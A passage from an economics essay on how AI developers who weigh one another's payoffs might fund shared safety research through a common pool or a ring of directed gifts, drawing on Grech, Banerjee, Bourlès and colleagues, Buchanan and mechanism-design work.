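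A profit-sharing contract can stand in for concern, but the share it requires also grows with the number of developers. Five developers need to share half of their payoffs, and a hundred would need to share about 98 percent. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) similarly reports that cooperation in social dilemmas with many participants may require them to share almost all of their rewards, although in some games a suitable pattern of transfers keeps the difficulty from growing with the number of players.

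If newcomers don't reduce everyone's return, as may be true of published research, the threshold stays at 0.6 for a group of any size.

### When later projects are worth less

The all-or-nothing result depends on every unit of research being worth as much as the last, which is doubtful for safety research. If developers fund the best projects first, the multiplier falls as the fund grows, and the threshold applies to each project in turn. Developers with fixed weights and the same own weight *c* will pay for another unit as long as its multiplier is at least *nc*. Five purely self-interested developers fund only projects that return at least 5 per unit. With own weights of 0.6, the cutoff falls to 3, and with own weights of 0.4, it falls to 2. The group would gain from every project that returns more than 1, but the developers fund all of these only if each weighs all five companies equally.

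*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) contains a simple case of this, in which the multiplier drops once, from $k_1$ to $k_2$. The players give part of their rewards to one another, and the share *s* that each keeps acts as the weight on their own payoff. They contribute everything if *s* is below $k_2/n$, and only part of what they have if *s* is between $k_2/n$ and $k_1/n$. With five players and a multiplier that drops from 4 to 2, any share between 0.4 and 0.8 leads to partial funding, whereas a constant multiplier would allow it only at a single value of *s*.

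Banerjee (2025), in *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, works out a fuller model. Each member of a group divides its income between its own consumption and a public good, and gets less out of each additional unit of either. It also counts every other member's satisfaction at a fraction κ of its own, where κ lies between 0 and 1. (Banerjee writes this fraction as α, but it is not Apt and Schäfer's α.)

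The model has exactly one Nash equilibrium. All contributors end up with the same private consumption, so anyone whose income is above that level gives the excess to the fund, and anyone below it gives nothing. As developers care more about one another's payoffs (a higher κ), that level falls and total funding rises gradually instead of jumping from nothing to everything.

Banerjee illustrates this with two members whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of the logarithms of their private consumption and of the public good. Suppose the weights are equal and the members are two developers with 10 each. A planner maximizing their total satisfaction would spend 10 on research and leave each developer with 5. Self-interested developers would spend about 6.7 between them. With κ at one half they would spend about 8.6, and the total approaches 10 as κ approaches one. Banerjee proves that when every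 member contributes, the total always falls short of the planner's. Moving 2 from one developer to the other would leave the total at 8.6, because the richer one would give 2 more and the poorer one 2 less.

### How altruists can fund too much

Larger differences in income do change the total. In the table, κ stays at one half and the combined income stays at 20, so the planner would always spend 10 on research.

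| Incomes | Poorer developer gives | Richer developer gives | Total spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 5 and 15 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 19 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the developers spend more on research than the planner would. The richer developer cares about the poorer one, which has almost nothing, and paying for research is the only way it can help. If it didn't care about its rival, it would spend 9.5, slightly less than the planner. Nobody could overfund Grech's pool in this way if the multiplier were above 1, because every unit paid in would produce more than it cost.

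Banerjee then lets members give each other money directly. With incomes of 1 and 19, the richer developer gives the poorer one about 2.3, and research spending falls to exactly 10, the planner's figure. Private consumption is then about 3.3 for the poorer developer and 6.7 for the richer, still less equal than the planner would make it. With incomes of 5 and 15, the richer developer makes no transfer, because the gap is too small given how much it cares about the other's payoff.

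Whether 11.4 is too much depends on whether the planner can move money between the developers. Banerjee's planner can do this as well as choose the amount of research. A planner who had to leave the poorer developer with its 1 would spend about 12.7 on research. The richer developer spends less than that because it gives its rival's satisfaction only half the weight of its own. The waste comes from the lack of a direct transfer, so Banerjee concludes that a public good can't replace direct payments to the poor when incomes are very unequal.

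## Giving to chosen recipients

The rich developer in Banerjee's model overspent on research because it had no other way to help a poor one. With directed giving, a developer can help another developer it cares about directly. The outcome then depends on who cares about whom, which made no difference in the pool when developers had fixed weights.

### A fixed ring

In a ring where each developer can give only to the next, developer *i* keeps $1-\pi_i$ and receives *p* times whatever the developer before it gave:

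$$x_i = 1-\pi_i+p\,\pi_{i-1}.$$

With fixed weights, each unit given changes the giver's utility by

$$-c+p\,w_{i,i+1}.$$

A developer therefore gives everything if its own weight is below *p* times its concern for its neighbour, and nothing if its own weight is above that. Its concern for everyone else doesn't affect the decision, because its gift doesn't reach them.

At a multiplier of 3, a developer that puts a weight of 0.6 on its own payoff gives if it puts the remaining 0.4 on its neighbour's payoff, but not if it spreads the 0.4 evenly over the payoffs of four rivals.

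A developer that cares only about itself and its neighbour has a concern of 1 − *c* for the neighbour. The condition becomes $c \le p(1-c)$, or

$$c\le\frac{p}{p+1},$$

which is 0.75 in the running example. At that threshold, the developer values its neighbour's unit at a third of its own, and the neighbour gets three units for each one given. The number of developers doesn't appear in the formula, so a ring of fifty needs no more concern per developer than a ring of five. It does need fifty companies that can each stand next to one they care about.

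Grech proves that the same condition applies to Cobb-Douglas utility, as long as all the developers are on the same side of it. Full giving is an equilibrium if every developer's own weight is at most *p* times its concern for the next developer, and zero giving is an equilibrium if every developer's own weight is at least that much.

His theorem doesn't cover a ring with one selfish member, but we can calculate the effect. Suppose company A cares only about itself, while B, C, D and E each put a weight of 0.6 on themselves and 0.4 on the next company in the ring. A keeps its unit, so B receives nothing. With fixed weights, B still passes on its whole unit, and the total is 13 instead of 15. With Cobb-Douglas utility, B gives less because it received nothing, and C then gives slightly less because it received less from B.

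| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 3.21 |
| Final payoff | 4 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 2.53 | 3 | 11.42 |

The group loses about 3.6 from A's missing unit in this case, compared with 2 under fixed weights. Grech warns that a designer who chooses the players' order without knowing who cares about whom can break the chain in this way.

The chain can also break when every developer cares a great deal about another developer, if its gift goes to someone else. For this reason, *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) uses one network for whom a player's investment affects and another for whom the player cares about. In a ring, the designer decides whom each gift reaches, so concern for a company two places along does not encourage a developer to give.

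### Gifts split among several recipients

Grech's general mechanism divides each gift equally among the next *m* players. He calls it a giving circle, and *m* is its reach. A developer then receives a share from each of the *m* developers before it:

$$x_i = 1-\pi_i+\frac{p}{m}\sum_{j=i-m}^{i-1}\pi_j .$$

The condition for full giving is

$$c\;\le\;\frac{p}{m}\sum_{k=i+1}^{i+m}w_{ik}\qquad\text{for every developer } i,$$

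where the count starts again at developer 1 after developer *n*. When *m* is smaller than *n*, the right-hand side is *p* times the developer's average concern for its recipients. With a reach of 2, a developer that puts 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on the next company and 0.1 on the one after has an average concern of 0.2. Three times 0.2 is 0.6, so it is indifferent. It would also be indifferent if it put 0.1 on the next company and 0.3 on the one after, because both get the same share.

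When a developer keeps its money, a longer reach spreads the loss over more recipients. In the simple ring, the non-giver's neighbour loses 3. With a reach of 2, the next two developers lose 1.5 each. A developer can still end up with nothing at any reach below *n*, but only if it gives its whole unit and all *m* of its donors keep theirs.

At *m* = *n*, the giver is one of its own recipients, so the sum covers all the weights and equals one, and the condition becomes the pool's threshold of *p*/*n*. A gift to all four rivals resembles a payment into a pool of five, except that none of it comes back to the giver. The highest own weight that allows full giving is then $p/(p+n-1)$, or about 0.43, compared with 0.6 in the pool. The difference is smaller in large groups, because a large pool returns almost nothing to the giver. With a hundred developers and the same multiplier, the two thresholds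 are 0.0294 and 0.03.

### Equilibria that fall apart

Grech's theorem is slightly weaker for directed gifts than for the pool, where there is only one pure equilibrium. For shorter reaches, he shows only that there is one strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by changing its choice. There can be other equilibria in which some players would lose nothing by changing.

His example is a ring of four players with a multiplier of 1. Players 1 and 3 are completely selfish. Players 2 and 4 each put a small weight on the other and the rest on themselves, but they are on opposite sides of the ring, so neither can give to the other. No player cares about its own neighbour, so by the theorem the only strict equilibrium is for nobody to give. Yet gifts of 0, 1, 0 and 1 are also an equilibrium.

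In this equilibrium, players 2 and 4 give away everything and receive nothing from their selfish donors, so both have a payoff of zero. Because player 4 has nothing, player 2's Cobb-Douglas utility is zero whatever it does, and it can't gain by ceasing to give to a neighbour it doesn't care about. The same is true of player 4.

If player 2 keeps even one cent, its payoff is no longer zero. Player 4's utility then rises with its own payoff, so player 4 wants to keep its whole unit. Once player 4 has something, player 2 also wants to keep its whole unit, and nobody gives. Grech calls such cases "coincidental coordination". He also constructs the reverse case, with gifts of 1, 0, 1 and 0 in a group whose only strict equilibrium is full giving.

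These equilibria are an artifact of the formula and would not matter in designing a real fund. With fixed weights, player 2 would lose by giving and would stop. With Cobb-Douglas utility, the equilibria disappear if every player has some other income, however small, because no payoff can then be zero. Grech instead rules them out by assuming that each developer cares only about others its gifts can reach. A developer can then always get positive utility by leaving something for itself and everyone it cares about. Under that assumption, the equilibrium is again unique whenever all developers are strictly on the same side of the condition.

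### When developers choose the recipient

A real company that wants to pay for another's security testing can choose which company to fund, not just the next one in a ring. Grech's theorem doesn't cover this choice because he fixes the recipients in advance, but the same formulas show what would happen if companies could choose.

With fixed weights, a unit for company *k* is worth $p\,w_{ik}$ to the giver, so the best recipient is the company with the largest weight. The developer gives that favourite everything if

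$$\frac{w_{ik}}{c}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p},$$

and otherwise gives nothing to anyone. At a multiplier of 3, the favourite's unit must be worth at least a third of the developer's own. If every developer has such a favourite, they all give everything and the total of material payoffs is as high as it can be.

The money may be spread very unevenly, though. If each of five developers picked its favourite at random from the other four, each would be the favourite of exactly one other in only 44 of 1,024 cases, or about 4 percent. In the rest, at least one developer would receive more than one gift and at least one would receive none. With fixed weights, a developer that receives nothing still gives away its whole unit, which a real company seems unlikely to do.

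With Cobb-Douglas utility, developers value an increase in a recipient's payoff more when that payoff is low, so they give less to a recipient whom others also fund. Suppose there are three developers and a multiplier of 2. Each developer puts a weight of 0.4 on its own payoff and 0.6 on the payoff of a single favourite. Developers 2 and 3 both favour developer 1, and developer 1 favours developer 2. In the only equilibrium, developers 1 and 2 each give their whole unit and developer 3 gives 0.2.

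Developer 1 then receives 2.4, developer 2 receives 2, and developer 3 is left with the 0.8 that it kept. To check that nobody wants to change, compare $p\,w/x$ for the favourite with $c/x$ for the giver:

- For developer 1, a slightly larger gift is worth 2 × 0.6/2 = 0.6 and costs 0.4/2.4 ≈ 0.17, so it gives all it can.
- For developer 2, the gift is worth 2 × 0.6/2.4 = 0.5 and costs 0.4/2 = 0.2, so it also gives all it can.
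- For developer 3, the gift is worth 0.5 and costs 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so it stops at 0.2.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, Cobb-Douglas | 2.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Free choice, fixed weights | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Pool, either formula | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Developer 3 holds back because nobody gives to it and its favourite is already three times as rich. The pool avoids this by returning the same amount to everyone. The pool's threshold here is 2/3, well above 0.4, so all three would contribute in full.

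Neither of the two possible rings would help, because one requires developer 2 to give to developer 3, the other requires developer 1 to do so, and neither of them cares about developer 3. If developer 1 split its concern evenly between the other two, it would give half a unit to each. The other two would each give about 0.86, and the total would rise to 5.7, still below the optimum.

The developers might not agree to switch to the pool, either. Developer 1's utility would fall from about 2.15 under free choice to 2 in the pool, and developer 2's would fall from 2.23 to 2. Only developer 3, whose utility under free choice is 1.55, would prefer the pool, so the pool would lose a vote even though it produces more in total.

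Adding further developers that also favour developer 1 hardly raises the amount given. Three admirers like developer 3 would give 0.11 each, or a third of a unit between them. Eight would give 0.42 between them, and however many there were, they would never reach half a unit. Bergstrom's remark that a person's income is like a public good to those who care about that person applies here, since each admirer gives less because the others have already made developer 1 richer. (With eight admirers, the group would have ten members and the pool's threshold would be only 0.2, so the pool would collect nothing at all.)

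The loss is large in this example because the developers have nothing except the gifts. If each had another 100 units from the rest of its business, all three would give in full, as they do with fixed weights. Popularity should therefore do more damage among small research groups that depend on grants than among large companies.

### Money passing through a network

*Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2016; published in *Econometrica* in 2017) also studies agents who choose whom to give to. The agents have different incomes and may give any amount of money to anyone, and the recipient gets the full amount. As Banerjee notes, the model has no public good.

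Each agent gets satisfaction *u* from the money it ends up with, and each further unit adds less. It also counts the satisfaction of others at fractions that may differ from one person to the next. Writing $\kappa_{ij}$ for the fraction that agent *i* applies to agent *j*, and $y_i$ for what agent *i* has after all gifts, its utility is

$$v_i = u(y_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa_{ij}\,u(y_j).$$

All the fractions are below one. In equilibrium,

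$$u'(y_i)\;\ge\;\kappa_{ij}\,u'(y_j),\quad\text{with equality if } i \text{ gives to } j,$$

where $u'$ is the satisfaction from one more unit. An agent keeps giving until its last unit is worth as much to itself as it is, after the discount, in the recipient's hands. If satisfaction is the logarithm of money, the recipient ends up with exactly the fraction $\kappa_{ij}$ of what the giver has left. With a fraction of one half and incomes of 10 and 2, company A gives company B 2, which leaves them with 8 and 4.

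In this model, givers always end up richer than their recipients. If A gives to B and B gives to C, then C has less than A, so C never gives to A. Bourlès and colleagues conclude that gifts can't run in a circle. They do in Grech's ring because of the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, a developer in the ring would give only if it valued its neighbour's unit at least as highly as its own, and Bourlès and colleagues assume that nobody is that generous. A ring of gifts therefore makes sense only if each company can do something for the next that is worth more than it costs.

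Although the agents have separate aims, their equilibrium choices together maximise a single function. Its value is higher when money is distributed more equally, minus a penalty for each transfer that is larger when the giver cares less about the recipient. Bourlès and colleagues use this to show that the final distribution of money is the same in every equilibrium. The transfers are also the same, except in rare borderline cases.

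Money moves along the strongest chain of concern, which may include an intermediary. Suppose A cares about B at 0.5, B cares about C at 0.5, and A cares about C directly at only 0.2. The chain through B has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so A never gives to C directly. If A has 14 and the others have nothing, A gives B 6, B passes 2 on to C, and they end with 8, 4 and 2. Intermediaries become unnecessary if people care about one another's overall satisfaction, including the satisfaction that comes from caring about others. A would then count C's welfare through B's concern for it, and could give to C directly.

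Agents connected by gifts behave as though they had pooled their incomes. If A, B and C started with 10, 3 and 1 instead of 14, 0 and 0, A's gift to B would shrink to 2 and B's gift to C would shrink to 1, but the three would still finish with 8, 4 and 2. A small grant to C funded by a tax on A would leave these payoffs unchanged, because A and B would cut their gifts to match. A grant to C from outside the group would raise all three payoffs, and C would keep only a seventh of it.

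This offsetting works only among agents whom gifts already connect. Bourlès and colleagues simulated 20 agents with random incomes who all cared about one another, by random fractions between 0.25 and 0.75. Gifts connected the whole group in only 0.6 percent of 1,000 runs. When the group splits into separate parts, taking money from a rich agent can hurt the poor agents it supports. In one of their examples, three agents have incomes of 3, 8 and 0. The second gives 3 to the third, so they end with 3, 5 and 3. A policy that changes the incomes to 5, 5 and 1 makes them more equal, but the second agent then gives only 1, and they end with 5, 4 and 2. The third agent gains 1 in income but loses 2 in gifts.

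More concern can have the same effect. If a company comes to care more about an outsider, it gives the outsider more and has less left for those it already supported. Bourlès and colleagues give an example with two groups of three, in which the richest member of the poorer group starts giving to the poorest member of the richer group. As a result, the lowest payoff of the six falls from 13 to 12 and the highest rises from 20 to 21.

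Donors in these networks also free ride on one another. Suppose two companies with 10 each don't care about each other, but both value the payoff of a third company, which has nothing, at half their own. Each gives 2, and the three end with 8, 8 and 4. Both donors would prefer that each give 3.3, but neither will give that much alone, because it would bear the whole cost of the extra giving while the other shared the benefit. Bourlès and colleagues note that the equilibrium typically leaves room for everyone to gain, except when a single donor supports everybody else.

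### Recipients that count on help

So far, we have assumed that recipients do nothing to attract gifts. But a company that expects a rival to pay for its safety testing may spend less on testing itself. The economist James Buchanan described the general problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (republished in *The Independent Review* in 2025): people who can rely on someone else's help have a reason to stop helping themselves.

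Buchanan set this out as a two-player game, which Sescon reproduces in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*. In the version below, company A is the Samaritan and company B is the recipient. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's ranking first.

| | B keeps up its own safety work | B cuts its own safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| A does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

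A prefers to help B no matter what B does. B knows this, so it cuts work that it would have kept up if it expected no help. A could threaten to withdraw its help, but if B cut its work anyway, carrying out the threat would give A its worst outcome instead of its second best. Buchanan called this the active dilemma. In his passive dilemma, A wants to help only if B has cut its own work. Sescon's analysis finds two equilibria in the passive version, one where B keeps up its work and A doesn't help, and one where B cuts its work and A helps.

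Dughera and Marciano, in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, find that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma, and they add the displeasure a Samaritan feels at helping someone who doesn't return the kindness. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* goes further and argues that a sufficiently altruistic Samaritan faces no dilemma. When A helps and B cuts back, no other outcome in the table is better for both. This is a fair point about two people and a gift of money, but it is less convincing for safety, because the table ranks outcomes only by what the two companies want, and B's own safety work may also have protected its users and the public.

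Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. He imagines a farm household that works four hours a day and still doesn't have enough to eat. If it receives more food than it lacks, it may cut its work to two hours, but if it has spare land and receives a small tractor and training, it may work eight. In data on Philippine households, he finds that people generally worked less when they received more in gifts and remittances, though the relationship was reversed among those who worked the most. AI companies differ greatly from households, but the distinction between help that replaces effort and help that doesn't still applies. If A pays for a security test that B would have run anyway, B can cancel its own, but if A adapts a monitoring tool that flags suspicious behaviour for B's engineers to examine, the engineers' time becomes more valuable.

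How tempted the recipient is to be careless also depends on what it would save. Banerjee recalls Gary Becker's "Rotten Kid" result, which seems to contradict Buchanan. If one generous family member gives money to the rest, even selfish members will choose whatever maximises the family's total income, because their own share grows with it.

Both results appear in the earlier example, where A has 10, B has 2, and A gives until B has half as much as A, so B always ends up with a third of their combined money. Suppose B can spend 0.6 on a precaution that prevents a loss of 1.5. With the precaution, they have 11.4 in total and B ends up with 3.8. Without it, they have 10.5 and B ends up with 3.5. B therefore takes the precaution, as Becker's result implies.

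Suppose that the precaution costs no money but delays a product launch, and B's managers would give up 1 unit to avoid the delay. On its own, B would accept the delay, because the loss of 1.5 from skipping the precaution is worse. But if B can rely on A to raise its gift from 2 to 3, B loses only 0.5 by skipping it. B therefore launches on time, and A ends with 7 instead of 8. A shares B's financial losses but not its managers' impatience, so B is tempted to skip the precautions whose burdens A doesn't share.

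If A could commit to giving 2 and no more, B would bear the whole loss and take the precaution. But once the loss had happened, A would want to give 3. Sescon lists remedies meant to prevent this. The donor can announce conditions in advance and cut off help if the recipient breaks them, or hand the decision to an agent instructed to apply the rules. In Buchanan's game, if A makes a binding promise to help only if B keeps up its own work, B must choose between its second-best outcome and its worst. B therefore keeps working, and A gets its best outcome.

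## Which mechanism needs less concern

If everyone gives, five developers with a multiplier of 3 end with 15 in either the pool or the ring. The two mechanisms differ in how much the developers must care about one another to reach this result. Grech compares them at the same multiplier, although in practice a unit of money may buy more through one than the other.

### Concern for the nearest companies

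Grech makes the comparison for localised concern. Developers stand in a ring, and each cares only about itself and the next *l* companies. Suppose each gift goes in equal parts to the next *m* companies, where *m* is at least *l* but smaller than *n*. Everyone the giver cares about then receives a share of $p/m$. Its concern for them adds up to 1 − *c*, so it gives everything if

$$c\le\frac{p}{m}(1-c),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c\le\frac{p}{p+m}.$$

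The right-hand side falls as *m* grows, so a ring whose reach is exactly *l* needs less concern than any wider ring short of the pool (Grech's Observation 1). A wider ring only adds recipients the giver doesn't care about.

In the pool, the giver is one of the recipients, and the threshold is $p/n$. The ring of reach *l* allows a higher own weight than the pool if $p/n$ is smaller than $p/(p+l)$, which means

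$$p+l<n.$$

This is his Observation 2. In the running example, the simple ring needs less concern than the pool if developers care only about the next company, because 3 + 1 is less than 5. If they care about the next two, the ring of reach 2 and the pool need the same amount. If they care about three or four, the pool needs less.

For rings narrower than the developers' concern, the answer depends on how each developer divides its concern, so no equally general result exists. Grech works out the case where each developer divides it equally among the next *l* companies. Every reach up to *l* then has the same threshold, $p/(p+l)$. The table shows the highest own weight that sustains full giving with five developers and a multiplier of 3. A higher number means the mechanism works with more selfish developers.

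| Recipients of each gift | Concern only for the next developer | Concern split over the next two | Split over the next three | Split over all four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next developer (simple ring) | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Next two | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Next three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| All four rivals | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All five (pool) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

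The pool's row is constant because, in a pool, it doesn't matter whom a developer cares about. The simple ring has the best figure in the table, but also the worst when concern is spread evenly.

The ring's advantage grows with the size of the group. With ten developers, the pool allows an own weight of only 0.3, and every ring with a reach of up to six allows a higher one if its reach matches the developers' concern. Grech has much larger bodies in mind, such as the World Bank with its 189 members. At a multiplier of 3, a pool of that size would require own weights below 0.016, whereas a ring of countries that each cared about the next five would allow 0.375. Leading AI developers are few, so they have less to gain from a ring. A high multiplier also favours the pool. At 4, five developers who care only about their neighbours could use either mechanism, and above 4 the pool needs less concern.

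If research is worth less than it costs, a low threshold becomes an advantage. At a multiplier of 0.9, five developers in the simple ring would give everything away with a weight of up to 0.47 on their own payoffs, compared with 0.18 in the pool. Developers in the ring would have to value their neighbour's payoff above their own, which is hard to imagine a company doing.

### What the giver gets for its money

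A developer that puts one unit into the pool gets 0.6 back, so its net cost is 0.4. Each of its four rivals also receives 0.6, which is 1.5 per unit of net cost, or 6 for the four together. The simple ring gives the neighbour 3 per unit of net cost. The ring therefore does twice as much as the pool for a developer that cares only about its neighbour, but half as much for one that cares equally about all its rivals.

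The same calculation explains Observation 2. For each unit of net cost, the pool brings every rival $p/(n-p)$, and a ring of reach $l$ brings each recipient $p/l$. To a developer who cares about no rivals outside the ring's reach, the pool is as attractive as a ring that reaches $n-p$ companies. In the running example, $n-p$ is two, which explains the tie.

Real companies probably fall somewhere between caring about a single rival and caring about all of them equally. The simple ring needs less concern than the pool if each developer devotes more than $1/(n-p)$ of its total concern for others to its neighbour. With five developers, that is more than half. With ten, it is more than a seventh, and an even split would already give the neighbour a ninth. In a larger group, then, the ring needs less concern than the pool even if each developer only mildly prefers its neighbour, but both mechanisms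 need a lot. Ten developers who give their neighbour exactly a seventh of their concern must each put a weight of 0.3 or less on their own payoff under either mechanism.

With even concern, the two mechanisms are easiest to compare using α, the weight on the group's total. If a developer in the ring keeps its unit, it gains 1 and the group loses 2, so α must be at least 0.5 for it to give, compared with 0.2 in the pool. The ring's threshold is $1/(p-1)$ for any number of developers, and the pool's rises towards it as the group grows.

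Apt and Schäfer analyse the *n*-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can pay a cost to give every rival a fixed benefit. If the cost is 1 and the benefit 0.75, five players need an α of 0.5, as in the ring. If the benefit to each stays at 0.75 as more players join, ten players need only about 0.17. Directed help therefore gets easier to sustain as the group grows, provided that one company's use of it doesn't leave less for the others.

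### One selfish company among the five

The thresholds assume that all developers are on the same side of them. Suppose first that they are, and that each has Cobb-Douglas utility with a weight of 0.7 on its own payoff and 0.3 on the next developer's. The weight of 0.7 is above the pool's threshold of 0.6, so nobody gives to the pool and the total is 5. It is below the ring's threshold of 0.75, so everyone gives in the ring and the total is 15.

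Now suppose company A is wholly selfish, and B, C, D and E each put a weight of 0.5 on their own payoff and 0.5 on the next company's. The next company after E is A.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to the pool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Final payoff in the pool | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 13 |
| Gift in the ring | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Final payoff in the ring | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

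In the pool, A keeps its unit because it would lose 0.4 by giving it. B, C and D are each as rich as the company they care about, so the ordinary threshold applies, and they give because 0.5 is below 0.6. E nearly holds back because A is richer than E. But E gains 0.6 × (0.5/2.4 + 0.5/3.4) ≈ 0.213 from the last bit of its gift and loses 0.5/2.4 ≈ 0.208, so it gives everything.

In the ring, the comparison is between $3\times0.5/x$ for the recipient and $0.5/x$ for the giver:

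- B receives nothing from A. At a gift of 0.5, a little more would be worth 1.5/1.5 = 1 and would cost 0.5/0.5 = 1, so B stops there.
- C's last bit is worth 1.5/3 = 0.5 and costs 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33, so C gives everything.
- D and E each have 3, so the last bit costs them about 0.17. It is worth 0.5 to D and about 0.38 to E, and both give everything.

The pool's total is higher by 1 because B gives less in the ring. With fixed weights, B would give its whole unit and both totals would be 13, but B would be left with nothing. Under either formula, the pool spreads the loss from A's selfishness over everyone, while the ring puts most of it on B.

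When one member is selfish, the pool does better than the ring only if the others care enough to fund it without that member. If the other four have own weights of 0.7 instead of 0.5, they give nothing to the pool and the total is 5. In the ring, B gives 0.13, C 0.29, D 0.43 and E 0.46, and the total is 7.6. That is more than the pool's total, but far short of the 15 that the ring reaches when A gives too.

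A ring can also leave the selfish company out. If E cared about B instead of A, the designer could make a ring of B, C, D and E. All four would end with 3 and A would keep its 1. The total would be 13, the same as in the pool, but A would no longer profit from the others' gifts. A fund that publishes its research can't exclude A this way.

### What the designer has to know

A ring, unlike a pool, requires the designer to know whom each developer cares about, and even then there may be no suitable order. If two companies care only about C, only one of them can be placed directly before C in the ring.

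Grech lists this as a limitation, and it could be a serious one. Suppose again that each of five developers picks one favourite at random from the other four. A single ring lets every developer give to its favourite in only 24 of the 1,024 cases. In 20 more, two separate rings, one of two developers and one of three, would do so, and they would work just as well as a single ring because a ring's threshold doesn't depend on its size. In the other 980 cases, at least one developer has to give to a company that it doesn't favour. These odds would improve if developers cared about several companies, or if they tended to care about those that cared about them.

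A wider ring makes the order easier to arrange. With a reach of 2, two companies with the same favourite can stand one and two places before it, and both gifts will reach it. The drawback is a lower threshold for developers with a single favourite, 0.6 instead of 0.75.

Reach also matters if the designer has no information and must guess the order. If each developer has fixed weights and a single favourite, that favourite has a one in four chance of being next in line and a one in two chance of being among the next two. The table shows the average total for a random order.

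| Own weight of all five | Simple ring | Ring of reach 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

Grech concludes that the pool can be the less risky choice when information is limited, and the first row supports this. In the second row, though, the pool would be empty anyway, so the designer loses nothing by guessing at a ring.

He also argues that the information is often available, since citizens tend to care about their neighbours, countries about neighbouring countries, and people about others like themselves. It is harder to think of an equivalent for AI companies. Shareholdings are one possibility, since they are often public and have the same effect as concern. If A owned a third of B, three units for B would be worth one unit to A. At a multiplier of 3, A would then break even on a one-unit gift to B without caring about B. Few rivals are likely to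 hold stakes that large in one another, let alone stakes that form a ring.

### Why developers might misreport their concern

The designer could simply ask developers whom they care about. But the answers determine who gives to whom, so developers have reasons to lie.

A selfish company has the most obvious reason to lie about whom it cares about. If A admits that it cares about nobody, the designer can leave it out of the ring, and it ends with 1. If A claims to care about B, it gets a place in the ring. Giving is voluntary, so A can then keep its unit and end with 4.

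A company that cares about another may hide it. Suppose A and D each put a fixed weight of 0.7 on themselves and 0.3 on B, and each receives a full gift from its own donor. Only one of them can stand in front of B. If A does, it gives its unit, and A and B both end with 3, so A's utility is 3. If A pretends to prefer another company, D stands in front of B instead. B still ends with 3, but A keeps its unit and ends with 4, which raises its utility to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7. D has the same incentive to lie. If both lie, the designer may put neither of them in front of B.

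Grech hopes that future research will find mechanisms that get people to reveal their concerns truthfully. Daske and March (2023), in *Efficient Incentives with Social Preferences*, show that this is possible in a different setting, where payments depend on what people report. They begin with a simple game. Each of two players is either selfish or altruistic, with equal probability, and an altruistic player values the other's money at half its own. Only the player knows which it is. Both report their type at the same time, and each then pays or receives an amount that depends on the two reports:

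| | Other reports "selfish" | Other reports "altruistic" |
|---|---|---|
| Player reports "selfish" | pays 1 | receives 2 |
| Player reports "altruistic" | pays 2 | receives 1 |

A player that reports being altruistic lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other reports. An altruistic player values that 3 at 1.5, so it will make this report, but a selfish player won't. The report works like a directed gift with a multiplier of 3, and players reveal their concern by choosing whether to give it.

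Both types also want to take part. A selfish player gains 0.5 on average. An altruistic player loses 0.5 on average but values the other player's gain of 1.5 at 0.75. A third party pays out 2 when both players are altruistic and collects 2 when both are selfish, so it breaks even on average and can charge a small fee for running the game.

Daske and March generalize this. Any group of three or more can choose the option with the highest total material payoff, using payments that add up to zero. Each person does best on average by reporting truthfully if the others do, and the payments that reward truthful reports about concern also make everyone expect to gain from taking part. With only two people, no such payments exist without outside money, because each values their own money more than the other's and they can't both expect to come out ahead.

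This mechanism doesn't quite suit a ring of AI companies. The companies would have to know how likely each degree of concern is among the others and accept payments of any size once the reports were in, which would make the arrangement a binding contract rather than voluntary giving. The money also tends to go to whoever cares least. In the simple game, the selfish player earns 0.5 on average at the altruist's expense, which an altruistic company could find hard to explain to its shareholders year after year.

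Another approach is not to rely on concern. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2017) show in *Robust mechanism design and social preferences* that some standard mechanisms for trade and taxation systematically fail when people care about others' payoffs. They propose mechanisms that work both for selfish people and for people with social preferences of different kinds and strengths. Daske and March use the same idea in the part of their scheme that chooses between options. Its payments cancel the effect that a person's report would otherwise have on what others can expect to earn, so concern for others gives that person no reason to lie. A designer using this approach doesn't need to know who cares about whom, but gives up the help that concern provides in the pool and the ring.

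### Building concern instead of arranging gifts

A designer who can't find a good order for the ring might try to change whom developers care about. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* studies this problem for decisions such as wearing masks or getting vaccinated. The designer has a list of actions, each of which has a cost and strengthens or weakens certain relationships. A general appeal slightly raises concern between many pairs of people, a community meeting raises it more between fewer pairs, and a personal introduction creates one strong tie. The designer looks for the cheapest combination that makes the desired behaviour an equilibrium.

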